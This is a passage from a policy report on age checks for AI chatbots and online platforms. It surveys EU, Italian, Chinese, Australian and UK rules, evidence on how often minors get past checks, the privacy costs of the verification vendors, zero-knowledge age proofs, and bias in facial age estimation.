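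The GDPR applies to chatbots whether or not the DSA does. Companies that rely on a child's consent must make reasonable efforts to confirm that the child is old enough to give it or that a parent has agreed. Each country sets the minimum age between 13 and 16. Under guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, the strength of the check depends on the risk. Lueks and colleagues conclude that demanding documents for every service would typically be disproportionate, while access to adult content can justify a stricter check if it protects privacy. They also note that an age-checking company may itself need a parent's consent to process a child's data, but cannot know whether it does until it has checked the child's age.

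German law requires providers of digital services to let people use them anonymously or under a pseudonym where this is technically feasible and reasonable. Lueks and colleagues see a possible conflict between this rule and age checks that force people to register for services they could otherwise use without an account. A pass-or-fail token on a pseudonymous account would be easier to defend than a stored passport, and the European Commission's age verification app takes that approach.

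In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions.

### Italy's cases against Replika and ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used the GDPR against chatbots without age checks well before the Commission published its guidelines. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data. Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. In 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million and found that the age checks Luka had since added were still deficient.

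The ChatGPT case began in March 2023 with a similar order. ChatGPT had a minimum age of 13, but nothing enforced it. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and restored it about a month later, after it introduced age checks based on self-declaration, asking new users for a birth date and existing users to confirm that they were old enough.

In December 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, fined OpenAI €15 million. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and reportedly annulled it a year later. This outcome somewhat weakens the argument that the GDPR creates a general duty to check users' ages. But the fine also concerned OpenAI's use of personal data for training and its failure to report a data breach, so the outcome does not show that a court considers a typed birth date a sufficient age check.

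### China: the account already has a name

On 10 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued interim measures on AI services that imitate people, which took effect on 15 July. They cover services that simulate a person's personality, ways of thinking and style of communication to sustain an emotional interaction. According to Just Security, ordinary customer service and question-answering tools are exempt. The scope is therefore close to California's definition of a companion chatbot and much narrower than New York's.

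Chinese providers may not offer minors virtual companions or romantic partners, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). The ban has no exception for services that filter explicit replies. Providers must also avoid generating content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour or provoke extreme emotions, according to Macau Post Daily's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists other duties, including safety assessments, measures against addiction, and protections for elderly users, a group that the American chatbot laws leave out.

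A provider can enforce the ban on companions only if it knows which users are minors. China's existing identity rules make this much easier. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires providers of phone, messaging and online publishing services to obtain users' real identities and refuse service to users who withhold them. Buying a SIM card requires an identity document and, since 2019, a face scan. An app that registers users by phone number can therefore rely on a check the phone company has already made. The 2023 rules on AI-generated media also require providers to verify users' identities, for example by phone number or identity card number. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services* (2026) classifies Article 12 of the new measures as a user identification requirement too.

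A Chinese identity number contains its holder's date of birth, so a service that has the number can tell the holder's age without a selfie. It can still get the user's age wrong, because real-name registration shows who holds the account or SIM card, and that may be a parent whose child is using the phone. The draft measures of December 2025 dealt with this by requiring providers to be able to recognise minors, switch suspected minors to a restricted mode and let them appeal. This is close to what OpenAI does with age prediction, which suggests that providers still need to infer who is typing even when identification is compulsory.

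Chinese users can often go by a nickname, so they may be anonymous to one another, but the authorities can trace their accounts. A national digital identity service, launched in 2025 and officially voluntary, lets people prove who they are to an app without giving it their name or identity number. Like the EU's approach, it is meant to reduce what companies collect, but a government system handles the log-in and identifies the user. EU privacy law instead pushes towards checks in which neither the chatbot company nor the issuer of the proof can connect a person's identity with what they do online.

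## How often do minors get past age checks?

Most measurements come from pornography sites and social media, because governments required strict age checks there before they turned to chatbots. Many minors who want access still have it, only partly because they deceive the checks. In Australia, the most common reason children gave for still having their social media accounts was that the platform had never asked them to prove their age.

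Circumvention means getting past an age check by deceiving or avoiding it. Headline figures often combine children who do this with children who were never checked or whom the software mistook for someone older. The difference matters because making age checks stricter doesn't help on platforms that don't use them.

### Australia's under-16 limit

Since 10 December 2025, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and other large platforms have had to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from holding accounts. The law does not penalise children or their parents. According to Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban*, platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and blocked more than 300,000 others by March 2026. These totals don't measure how many children lost access, because a child may have several accounts and can open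 another after losing one.

eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) is more informative because the regulator surveyed the same 803 children, aged 10 to 15, just before the limit and again in March and April 2026. The share with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. Children can also use many of these platforms without an account, and the share who had used one in the previous four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. They reported using social media about as often as before.

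About seven in ten of the original account holders still had at least one account. Thirteen percent of all the children had lost every account, but most of them kept using the platforms without one. Only about 3% of the children went from having an account to not using these platforms at all.

eSafety asked the children with surviving accounts to explain them, and they could give several reasons. Half (50.2%) said a platform had not yet asked them to verify their age, 37.1% had an account that listed them as 16 or over, and 18.2% said the platform's check had got their age wrong. A parent had helped 10.9% of them. eSafety mainly blames the platforms, and the answers support that, although some children may have found it easier to say that nobody asked than to admit to a lie. Surviving accounts alone don't prove that a platform broke the law, as eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged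 for compliance issues* explains, because the regulator must show that the platform failed to take reasonable steps.

eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance update from March, reports that some platforms also let under-16s repeat the same check until it put them at 16 or over. With a threshold of 16, the bell-curve estimator from the earlier examples would pass 37% of 15-year-olds on one attempt, and 75% within three if each attempt were independent. Repeating the check probably helps less than this, because the software tends to overestimate the same faces each time.

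AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reported in June on a commercial survey by Pureprofile, which found that 78% of under-16s still used social media platforms. Only 31% of children had ever encountered a face scan, and close to half of those said they had passed as over 16. I put less weight on this survey than on eSafety's repeated survey, but both found that most children were still online and that many had never faced a serious check.

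### Pornography checks in the UK

UK rules have required highly effective age checks for online pornography since 25 July 2025. Visits to pornography sites fell by a third in three months, according to Ofcom figures in PC Pro's *The VPN hunt is on* (2026). The magazine notes that nobody can tell how many of the lost visitors were minors. Adults who don't want to show their face to a pornography site also leave.

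Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) has more direct evidence, from tracking the phones, tablets and computers of a panel of children aged 8 to 14 between October 2025 and March 2026. In a month, 8% of them opened a pornography site. Half of those children opened only sites with age checks, and the other half, 4% of the panel, reached at least one site that showed pornography without a check. Most visits (87%) lasted under 30 seconds, which suggests that children were often moving between sites in search of one without a check.

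One child accounted for more than half of the time the panel spent on pornography sites, and Ofcom removed that child from the totals. Five children visited such sites both in this study and in an earlier one, done before the checks began. Their visits to Pornhub, which had introduced checks, fell from 122 to eight, but four of the five visited more sites than before. Five children are too few to estimate a rate, and the panel left out 15-to-17-year-olds, who probably have the most interest in getting past the checks.

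Sites without age checks were easy to find. Of the 100 most popular pornography sites in the UK, 64 had checks by June 2026 and another ten blocked British visitors, which left 26 that people in the UK could visit without a check. Ofcom also tracked 17 sites that had never introduced checks, and traffic rose at ten of them. One went from nearly 10,000 daily visitors to around 25,000.

On dating apps, the checks seem to have made little difference to older teenagers. In December 2025, 12% of online 15-to-17-year-olds visited at least one of the three most popular apps, the same share as in May, before the duties began. The samples were small, with 193 teenagers in May and 118 in December. Still, the result is unsurprising, because several of the dating services Ofcom examined estimated age from faces without setting a challenge age above 18. Two of the four had no liveness check. The services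 have since begun to add higher challenge ages and liveness checks.

### VPN use

UK VPN use rose after age checks began, but Ofcom's figures don't separate children from adults, so they don't show how many minors use VPNs to get past the checks. Ofcom's July 2026 report estimated 2.2 million daily users, up from 1.2 million before the checks. An earlier Ofcom report described a temporary rise to about 1.5 million, followed by a fall to 900,000 by November 2025. The two reports differ on whether the increase lasted.

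Surveys suggest that most children who use VPNs do not use them to avoid age checks, though some may not admit to it. In March 2026, Ofcom found that a quarter of 11-to-17-year-olds had used a VPN in the previous six months, but only 5% of all the children had used one to reach content or features meant for older people. In BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey for the British government, the most common reason children gave for using a VPN was keeping their activity private. Parents paid for the VPN in 43% of cases.

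### Search and traffic in US states

US states began requiring age checks for pornography sites at different times, so researchers can compare states with and without such laws. Ofcom cites a 2023 study of search behaviour by Lang and colleagues, who used a synthetic control, which compares a state with a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble it before the law. In the study, searches for sites that followed the laws may have fallen, but sites that ignored them strengthened their market position. Two 2026 studies, by Agarwal and colleagues and by Brown, Davis and Pope, found the same shift in visits to the sites.

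*When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (Tech Policy Press, 2025), an article by New York University researchers, adds that some users in these states turned to VPNs. Search and traffic data show where people go, but we can't tell from them what share of minors get past the checks, because adults who refuse to upload a driving licence make the same searches.

### Four ways round a check

In a May 2026 BMG Research survey of 2,299 UK children aged 11 to 17, 39% said they had got past an age check at least once, and another 14% said they had tried and failed. About three-quarters of those who had tried had therefore succeeded. The question covered tick boxes and typed birth dates as well as face scans and ID checks, and most of the reported successes seem to have been against the simpler checks. The 39% figure is therefore not the failure rate of facial age estimation.

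The next table separates the ways minors get past age checks. The first two British figures are estimates based on the 24% of children who had posed as someone else and the methods they described.

| Route | UK: share of all 11-to-17-year-olds who had ever used it | Australia: share of 10-to-15-year-olds with surviving accounts who gave it as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| False birth date | About 11% | 37% |
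| Another person's ID, or a disguise | Up to about 5% | 12% |
| Apparent location elsewhere | 10% | 7% |
| Choosing a service because it had no check | 37% | Not asked |

The two columns have different denominators, so readers can compare routes within a country but not rates between countries. In both countries, more children used a false birth date than another person's ID or a disguise. The 37% in the last row may include children using services that had no reason to check anyone's age, since over half of that group were looking for games and a third for online shopping.

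British children mostly learned from friends how to get past age checks, and only 4% of all children said a parent had actively helped them. A quarter of parents said their child had got past a check, so parents may know more about this than people assume.

### Which routes work on chatbots

Minors can enter a false birth date when they sign up for ChatGPT, as they can on most social media, but OpenAI's age prediction may still identify them as minors afterwards. Four of the social media services that Ofcom examined use a similar method, so they are the closest comparison. Ofcom compared the number of users that these services treated as children with its own estimates of how many children used them. Some of the four had consistently lower numbers, and Ofcom concluded that they may have failed to detect a significant proportion of children. Part of the gap could be because Ofcom's estimates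 included people who were not logged in. Ofcom did not publish the size of the gap.

Using an adult's face or ID may work better for a minor on ChatGPT than entering a false birth date, because verified accounts are exempt from age prediction. If a 15-year-old's older cousin passes the check for him, he gets the adult version and also switches off the system most likely to notice him. OpenAI could close this gap by continuing to run age prediction on verified accounts, but it would then be analysing adults who verified partly to avoid that. Borrowing an adult's existing account is riskier for the minor if the adult has never verified, because age prediction can then use the minor's own conversations as evidence of his age.

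Faking their location should do little to help minors get past age prediction that a company applies everywhere. It could help them much more from January, when New York's rules will require checks that a user in New Jersey may not face.

Moving to another service is probably easier with chatbots than with social media, because a teenager who leaves ChatGPT loses mainly saved conversations, while one who leaves Instagram loses contact with friends who stay. In this respect chatbots resemble pornography sites, where the British and American evidence of users moving elsewhere is strongest. The NYU researchers expect age laws to push some children towards offshore chatbots or open-weight models, which no age check can reach. Running a model at home takes some technical skill, so more teenagers will probably choose an unregulated app.

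There is little direct evidence from chatbots. ChatGPT's age check reportedly misses 12% of minors, but that figure may not cover minors who lied about their age. The Common Sense Media test of accounts with adult birth dates comes closer to measuring circumvention, but it was small and used testers posing as children. eSafety found no significant change in how often Australian children used chatbots after the social media age limit began. This is weak evidence that children did not move from social media to chatbots in large numbers, and it doesn't show where children go when a chatbot turns them away.

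### Can a leaky check still be worthwhile?

Defenders of age limits reply that a check doesn't have to stop everyone. When a study showed that most Australian teenagers were still on social media, the government compared its age limit to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026). Some teenagers drink anyway, but a drinking age can still be worthwhile if others drink less or start later.

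The comparison with alcohol is reasonable, and some of the evidence supports it. In Ofcom's study, half of the children who opened pornography sites opened only sites with age checks. Among British children who had got past a check, 44% said that harder or more accurate checks would make them less likely to do it again, and 12% said nothing would. In Australia, the share of children who agreed that most people their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, which could make it easier for the next group of ten-year-olds to wait. But the comparison justifies a limit only if use falls or starts later, and in the first three months of Australia's limit, children reported using social media as often as before.

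To find out how much age checks reduce minors' use of these services, researchers would need to follow the same children before and after a check begins and compare them with similar children who don't face one. They would need records from the children's devices, because people misremember how long they spend online and may hide what they do. The records would have to cover services without checks too, or children who switched apps would be counted as having stopped. It would also help to know the age at which children first use a service, since a two-year delay could be valuable even if nearly everyone eventually joins.

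eSafety's evaluation has part of this design. It will follow more than 4,000 children and their families for over two years and collect phone-tracking data, but the limit applies nationwide, so there are no Australian under-16s without it to compare them with. The American chatbot laws could supply that comparison, because they start in some states and not others.

The most useful missing figure that operators could supply is how long a minor who gave an adult's birth date keeps the adult version, measured on real teenagers who take part with their parents' consent. If ChatGPT caught half of them within a week and nearly all within a month, a 12% miss rate on a given day would matter much less than if it never caught the same 12%.

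## What do the checks cost in privacy?

An age check that stops some minors also collects information from the adults who pass it. The amount depends on how the camera images are handled, and OpenAI and Anthropic use three different arrangements.

| Check | What the user gives | How long the verification company keeps it | What the chatbot company gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, age | Live selfie, government ID or both | Persona deletes images within seven days | A birth date or an age estimate |
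| Claude, age | Selfie, photo of an ID or Yoti credential | Yoti deletes everything once it has checked the age | A pass or a fail |
| Claude, identity | Government ID, sometimes with a live selfie | Anthropic sets the period but does not publish it on its help page | Access to the records on Persona's platform |

For ChatGPT, OpenAI accepts an ID only if the full name, birth date and photograph are visible, though users may cover the document number. Persona therefore sees the name, but OpenAI does not. OpenAI does receive the full birth date, which is more than it needs. Confirmation that a user is over 18 would be enough to give them the adult version, and it would narrow down their identity much less. The seven-day limit covers only the images, and OpenAI keeps the birth date under its general privacy policy.

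Claude's age check passes on the least information. Yoti briefly sees a face or a document and knows that the person wants a Claude account, which is not very sensitive.

For the identity check, Anthropic is the "data controller", the legal term for whoever decides how personal data may be used and for how long. Its staff can open a user's verification records on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but Anthropic does not copy the images to its own systems. In April, according to Gizmodo, Anthropic promised that Persona would delete the data within limits Anthropic had set, but did not say what those limits were. Persona deletes the data it handles for OpenAI within seven days, so a longer period would be a choice. Anthropic may have a good reason to keep the data longer, since a company needs something to compare if it wants to recognise a banned user who comes back, but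 it could still publish the limit.

### What a verified name adds

For some services, the check itself reveals something private. Where the law requires age checks only for sexual material, a person's record in the verification company's database amounts to a statement that they wanted to see pornography. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin makes this point in *Privacy-Preserving Age Verification* (2025) against schemes that keep records for auditors. With chatbots, the sensitive record is the conversations, which the chatbot company has anyway, so the effect on privacy depends on whether the check attaches a name to them.

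An identity check adds little to what a chatbot company knows about many of its users. Someone who pays by card and has asked for help with their CV has already told the company who they are. The check reveals much more about a woman who opened an account with a throwaway email address to ask how to leave a violent husband. Neither age check would send her name to the company, but Claude's identity check would make it available.

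### Breaches

The clearest evidence of harm comes from Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers. In October 2025 it disclosed that hackers had obtained the government IDs of more than 70,000 users (Gioino, 2026, *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*). The hackers got them from 5CA, a customer support contractor. Discord said the breach affected only people who had contacted its support or trust and safety teams. Many of them were appealing against a decision about their age.

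Discord now promises that its vendors delete documents quickly, usually as soon as they have confirmed an age. But this promise covers the automatic check, so it does little for people who have to send their passport to a support desk after the check wrongly rejects them. Those people bear most of the risk of a leak.

In July 2025, hackers stole selfies and driving licence data from Tea, an app on which women warn each other about men. Bellovin notes that the app had collected them to confirm that new members were women.

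Short retention limits how many people a breach can expose. Suppose the 35 million adults wrongly flagged as minors by ChatGPT in the earlier example all verified their age, spread evenly over a year. With a seven-day limit, Persona would hold the images of about 670,000 people at any moment, which is still nearly ten times as many as the Discord leak exposed. If Persona kept images for a year, a single break-in could expose all 35 million people.

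### Persona's watchlist checks

In February 2026 researchers found 2,456 files of Persona's website code on a publicly accessible server, at an address authorised for US government use. The code showed that Persona's software can run 269 kinds of check, including comparing a face with watchlists, screening people against lists of politically exposed persons, and searching for "adverse media" in 14 categories such as terrorism and espionage. The Rage, which published the original report, wrote that the software performs these checks once a user verifies their identity.

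Rick Song, Persona's chief executive, told Gioino that the checks are options and that no client needs all of them. An employer's background check would use more of them than a social network's age check. He described the files as a readable version of code that already runs on every user's device, and denied any relationship with the data company Palantir or with ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. People suspected a relationship because an investment firm run by Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, has put money into Persona. Persona later added that the address had never had a federal customer or held customer data, according to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say*.

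Song is right that the code shows what the product can do, not what it did to any particular person. Gizmodo later went further than the evidence when it wrote that researchers had found Persona checking users' biometric data against government watchlists. It also wrote that the discovery led Discord to drop Persona, but both companies told Gioino that their trial had ended before the files came to light.

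OpenAI and Anthropic could settle the question for their own users by listing the checks they have switched on. OpenAI comes close, saying that Persona checks the birth date on an ID and matches the selfie with the photograph. Anthropic promises to use the data only to confirm who someone is, but later on the same page it adds "to meet our legal and safety obligations", which is broad enough to cover screening users against a sanctions list.

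### Legal demands and new uses

Police and courts can demand whatever a company still holds. Anthropic tells users that it will disclose verification data where valid legal process requires it. OpenAI also contacts the police on its own initiative, and Rijo reported that it made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. A verified name makes a referral more useful because it leads officers to a person and not just an email address, but it can also lead them to an innocent user, such as a novelist whose research the company mistook for a plot.

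Companies and governments can also find new uses for data that companies already hold. In June 2026 Anthropic added ID checks to its privacy policy at about the time the Trump administration ordered it to cut foreign nationals off from its newest models. Some users concluded that the checks were meant to enforce the order. An Anthropic engineer denied any connection and said that the change affected only a small subset of users. Gizmodo adds that the plans were older than the order and that most American driving licences do not show citizenship. But passports do, and Anthropic accepts them. There is no sign that the company sorted its users by nationality, but if a government ordered it to, it would already have some of the records it needed.

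U.S. law leaves a good deal of room for this. In February 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal children's privacy law, issued a policy statement to encourage age verification. Three advocacy groups objected that the statement "sets a weak federal floor" for how companies handle the data, according to EPIC's *FTC Should Develop Privacy-Protective Age Assurance Standards, Leading Orgs Say* (2026). New York's rule requiring immediate deletion is much stricter.

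Self-censorship has the least evidence behind it. The fall in visits to British pornography sites may mean some adults would rather leave than identify themselves, but leaving a website is different from avoiding a subject in conversation. A chatbot company could measure the effect by comparing what people ask before and after they verify, but it would have to analyse their conversations.

### The cost of age inference

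OpenAI's age prediction affects even users who are never asked for a selfie. To find the minors who gave a false age, the system has to analyse every account that claims to belong to an adult. Under the earlier assumption of 700 million adults and 50 million minors who lied, it would analyse the habits of 14 adults for each minor who lied. When OpenAI announced its plans, it conceded that they were "a privacy compromise for adults" but called the trade-off worthwhile, as quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

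The trade association for age-check companies, AVPA (2026), replies that age inference generally uses data people have already provided to make the service work, and creates no new surveillance if companies govern it properly. That is a fair point about data collection, but the system also creates new data by judging the user's age, based partly on what they talk about, and attaching that judgement to their account.

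In a 2024 Australian survey cited by Lueks and colleagues, only 16% of respondents were comfortable with age checks that track online activity, the lowest figure for any method. Far more accepted a one-time ID check or a single-use token. Respondents may have taken "tracking" to mean something broader than a chatbot company looking at its own records. Lueks and colleagues suggest that inference might be more acceptable as a backup, with users asked to verify again only when strong signals contradict their stated age. ChatGPT works roughly like this, except that OpenAI restricts the account first and asks for verification afterwards.

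### Proving an age without giving a name

Cryptographers have a way to avoid much of this. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The EU's age verification app can use one, and its technical specification explains the scheme in *ANNEX B*. It has four steps:

1. **Issuer.** An organisation that knows the person's age, such as a bank or a government ID service, puts its digital signature on a small file containing the statement "over 18: true". The file also contains a public key that belongs to the person's phone.
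2. **Wallet.** An app on the phone stores the file. The phone holds the private key that matches the public one.
3. **Proof.** A website that needs to know the person's age sends a random number, which the phone signs. The app then runs a calculation that comes out "true" only if the issuer's signature is genuine, the file contains "over 18: true", the phone's signature matches the key in the file, and the file has not expired. From this it generates a short mathematical proof that it knows a file for which the calculation comes out "true". The file stays on the phone.
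4. **Service.** The website checks the proof with the issuer's public key and the random number. It learns that the issuer vouches for an adult, but gets no name or birth date.

The random number stops anyone from reusing an old proof, and the phone's signature makes a copied file useless without the phone.

Websites receive a fresh proof each time because the signed file, though simpler to send, contains a unique signature. Two websites that received the same signature could tell that they had the same visitor, and an issuer that had kept a copy could tell them who the visitor was. A fresh proof prevents both, but it still shows the website which issuer signed the file, and so probably the user's country.

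On a chatbot, such a proof would stop the age check from adding a name to an account, but it would not make the account anonymous. The company would still have the email address, the payment details and everything the user had typed, and could still see the user's internet address. An "over 18" proof also would not work for Claude's identity check, because Anthropic wants the user's name.

### The EU's age verification app

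The European Commission announced in April 2026 that its age verification app was technically ready. National governments and companies can build their own versions from the code. Users prove their age once, with a passport, a national electronic ID, a banking app or a visit to somewhere like a post office. The app then saves only the fact that they are over the age limit, according to the Commission's *EU Age Verification Solution*. Biometric Update's *Breaking down the European Commission’s white label age verification app* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the phone itself compared a passport with a video selfie and sent nothing to an outside server.

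Seven countries are introducing the EU's age-verification app first. The Commission expects it to be available across the EU by the end of 2026, with no central database of who has verified their age. Reuters' *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026) contrasts this with Australia, which set an age limit and left platforms to find commercial vendors.

The Commission describes the app as based on state-of-the-art zero-knowledge proofs, but the specification offers them as "an experimental feature". It also notes that nobody had peer-reviewed the chosen scheme, although peer review is one of its own requirements. The designers preferred the scheme because it works with the security hardware in existing phones and requires no changes from issuers. In April the proofs were ready to switch on for Android, but iPhone users were to get batches of single-use tokens. Websites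 cannot link these tokens to each other, but the issuer signed each one, so in principle an issuer and a website could identify a user by comparing records.

Paul Moore, a British security consultant, bypassed the EU age verification app's protections in under two minutes. By deleting the stored PIN from a settings file, he could set a new PIN and keep the existing proof of age, according to SOFX (2026). He could also reset the limit on wrong guesses and turn off the fingerprint or face check. SOFX adds that the project's code page warned against real-world use. Another researcher, Baptiste Robert, confirmed Moore's findings, as heise online's *EU age verification app* reports. In *The EU's Age Verification App Was Hacked in Two Minutes*, an article for a company that sells VPNs, Zukas (2026) says the developers patched the fault the next day.

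Moore's attack requires access to files on the phone, so his demonstration supports a narrower worry than the "massive data leak" he predicted. A 14-year-old who borrows a parent's phone could use the parent's proof, but nobody could steal 70,000 passports this way. Faults like this can also be fixed, and researchers found them within a day partly because the code is public. Persona's and Yoti's customers have to rely on audits and the companies' promises instead.

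For now the app is meant for things like pornography, gambling and alcohol. The EU's proposed Kids Act, which is unrelated to the American bill of the same name, would extend age checks to AI services, according to *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (Burt, 2026). The European Parliament and the member states have not yet approved the act.

### What cryptography leaves unsolved

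Bellovin thinks the technical part of anonymous age verification is fairly straightforward but the rest may be impossible. Asked on a cryptography mailing list in July 2026 whether such verification was possible even in principle, he said it was, provided people can give an issuer suitable evidence of their age (Bellovin (2026), in *Anonymous age verification*). He thinks the biggest obstacle is that some people have no such evidence.

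Another problem is that people can lend their credentials. One scheme, related to the EU's, discourages this because anyone who has a credential that someone uses on websites can work out the secret key behind that person's main credential. This deters people only if the main credential is valuable, and many won't care if all it does is prove that they are over 18. To make it worth protecting, governments would have to use it for bank accounts, employment checks or vaccination records as well, and a government that revoked it could then shut someone out of all of them. A software patch can't fix this, because the added uses that discourage lending also give the issuer power over the holder.

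A single check at sign-up has a similar weakness. Bellovin warns that an adult could set up the login and then give the password to a minor, perhaps for a fee. An older cousin could likewise verify a 15-year-old's ChatGPT account. Requiring a new proof every month would help, and zero-knowledge proofs would make these checks much less intrusive than monthly selfies. But a child who uses the adult's phone as well as the password would pass every time.

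Issuers need supervision too. Some will check documents carelessly, and people who want to cheat will go to them. A regulator that audits issuers will need logs, which Bellovin expects to include names, addresses, ages and the documents people showed. The issuer would then hold the kind of identity database the system was meant to avoid, though it would show only who had obtained a credential, not where they had used it. Issuers also need funding. If websites pay, Bellovin expects them to recover the money through higher charges or more advertising, which involves tracking of its own.

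Researchers at Brave, which makes a privacy-focused web browser, argue that credentials from central authorities create new points of control and that many of the proposed proofs are still fragile (Celi, Den Hartog and Haddadi, *The limits of zero-knowledge for age-verification*). The EFF also rejects the idea that zero-knowledge proofs are a complete solution.

### The scientists' statement and the replies

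In early 2026, more than 400 security and privacy researchers signed a joint statement asking governments to pause the deployment of age assurance until scientists agree on its benefits and harms. According to AVPA's summary, they argued that people would have to prove their age for routine activities online far more often than they do offline, and that the infrastructure for these checks would be well suited to surveillance and central control. They also expected pressure to restrict VPNs, which many people use to protect their privacy.

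AVPA's main reply is that the scientists judged age assurance by its worst designs. In a "double-blind" design, the website does not learn who the user is and the issuer does not learn which website they visit. AVPA attributes exclusion to offering only one method. It also objects that the pause would leave children exposed to known harms, and that the British and Australian rules are already producing data that everyone can learn from.

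AVPA's reply is a stronger defence of methods chatbot companies could adopt than of those they use now. Persona and Yoti see the person's face or document and know which company asked for the check, so neither arrangement is double-blind. Some of AVPA's other answers would also reduce privacy. AVPA argues that VPNs need not be banned because services can detect evasion from technical and behavioural signs, but this means watching users more closely. Its answer to borrowed credentials is regular re-verification, which means more selfies unless the service accepts a wallet.

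Regulators have mostly held that companies can protect both children and privacy. Ofcom and the UK's data protection regulator published a joint statement to help services meet both sets of duties. Inside Privacy describes the statement as risk-based and technology-neutral, which leaves operators to choose their method. An operator that has already connected its sign-up page to Persona or Yoti has little commercial reason to add a wallet that gives it less information about users. Chatbot operators will therefore probably accept wallets only if a law requires it or enough users refuse the alternatives.

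## Who is wrongly restricted, and can they appeal?

When OpenAI rolled out age prediction in January 2026, adults complained that ChatGPT had moved them to its teen version. TechRadar, relying on users' own reports, describes "more than a few" such cases among paying subscribers but gives no count. It says the problem began in tests about two months earlier. The article suggests that new accounts, late-night use and questions about teenage subjects may trigger the restriction. A nurse who works nights and joined last month would fit two of those patterns, but OpenAI has not published which kinds of adult its system tends to misjudge.

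Adults can lose access to Claude under Anthropic's rules, but its help pages don't say how many have. Under the earlier assumptions, about 85% of the accounts Anthropic disabled as suspected minors' would belong to adults. The mobile app can also block adults because of the age set on their Apple or Google account. Anthropic warns that a parent may have set that age when the family created the account. If the parent entered the wrong birth year, a 19-year-old can be unable to sign in to Claude in the app.

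### Whose age the software gets wrong

An adult flagged as a possible minor can often prove their age with a selfie, but young adults are the least likely to pass. With a challenge age of 25, Yoti's algorithm would have sent 91% of 18-year-olds and 76% of 20-year-olds to a further check, according to the August 2025 tables of Hanaoka and colleagues.

The error in age estimates also varies with sex and region of birth. In *FATE*, a presentation of NIST's results for people aged 14 to 30, Hanaoka (2025) reported average errors ranging from 1.8 years for men born in eastern Europe to 3.3 years for women born in East Africa. These averages include overestimates, which never cause an adult to be refused.

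In the earlier bell-curve example, a threshold of 18 refuses 16% of 21-year-olds. If the software underestimated one group's ages by two years on average, it would refuse 37% of that group's 21-year-olds. If it overestimated another group's ages by two years on average, it would refuse only 5% of that group's 21-year-olds but admit 63% of the group's 17-year-olds.

NIST's tables by group mostly cover minors who pass as adults, so they give only indirect evidence about adults who are wrongly refused. Yoti's algorithm estimated that 5% to 12% of 17-year-old women were 25 or over, depending on which of three regions they came from, but no more than 2% of the men. If it tends to estimate women as older than men of the same age, it probably refuses more adult men. A newer algorithm from Entrust fits that pattern. Biometric Update reported in May 2026 that its false negative rate was 12.8% for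 men and 6.0% for women, both among the lowest so far. NIST (2026) report cards use that term for the share of people over the age limit whom the software fails to place above it. The Biometric Update article does not state the age limit.

The groups that age-estimation software misjudges most can change from one version to the next. Neurotechnology's first entry estimated that 84% of 17-year-old men born in West Africa were 25 or over, while its second estimated that 10% were. For those born in East Asia, the figure went from 36% to 37%. A study of one version is therefore a poor guide to who will have trouble with the next.

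NIST summarises the differences between regions with a Gini coefficient, in which zero means the same error rate everywhere. Among 17-year-old men, one of Idemia's algorithms wrongly passed between 0% and 3% in every region and scored 0.75, the most unequal result of the 33 algorithms. Hangzhuo AIlu's wrongly passed between 34% and 68% and scored 0.15, one of the most equal. A company that chose by this score alone would prefer Hangzhuo AIlu's algorithm, even though it made far more errors in every region.

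The gaps are narrowing. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that in February 2026 the developer ROC reached average errors of 2.5 years for West African men and 2.9 for West African women, the lowest NIST had recorded for either group.

### Skin tone and disability

NIST does not measure skin tone. Hanaoka and colleagues use region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity because they consider skin tone estimates from photographs unreliable, and because software may respond to many other features, such as jaw shape.

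The Australian government's trial examined skin tone, but its findings are disputed. The final report found no significant evidence that error rates differed systematically between skin tone groups, yet Biometric Update quotes the trial as also acknowledging more false positives for people with darker skin. The Guardian then analysed the trial's data and found the software less accurate for people of Indigenous or south-east Asian background, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. The software made errors in both directions, so adults from these groups were more likely to be classed as underage. Finding no statistically significant difference is weak reassurance, because a trial with few people in a group can easily miss a real one.

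Much less is known about disabled people. The Free Speech Union, an Australian campaign group critical of age checks, says the Australian trial produced no evidence about them, and NIST doesn't break down its results by disability. NIST's closest test is of glasses, which increased the error of four of its six original algorithms. Errors could plausibly be larger for people whose faces differ from most training photographs because of surgery or a facial condition. People who are blind or have a tremor may also struggle to hold a phone correctly for a live selfie. OpenAI lets people who can't take a selfie use an ID, although that may not be enough in Italy.

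### Adults without an acceptable document

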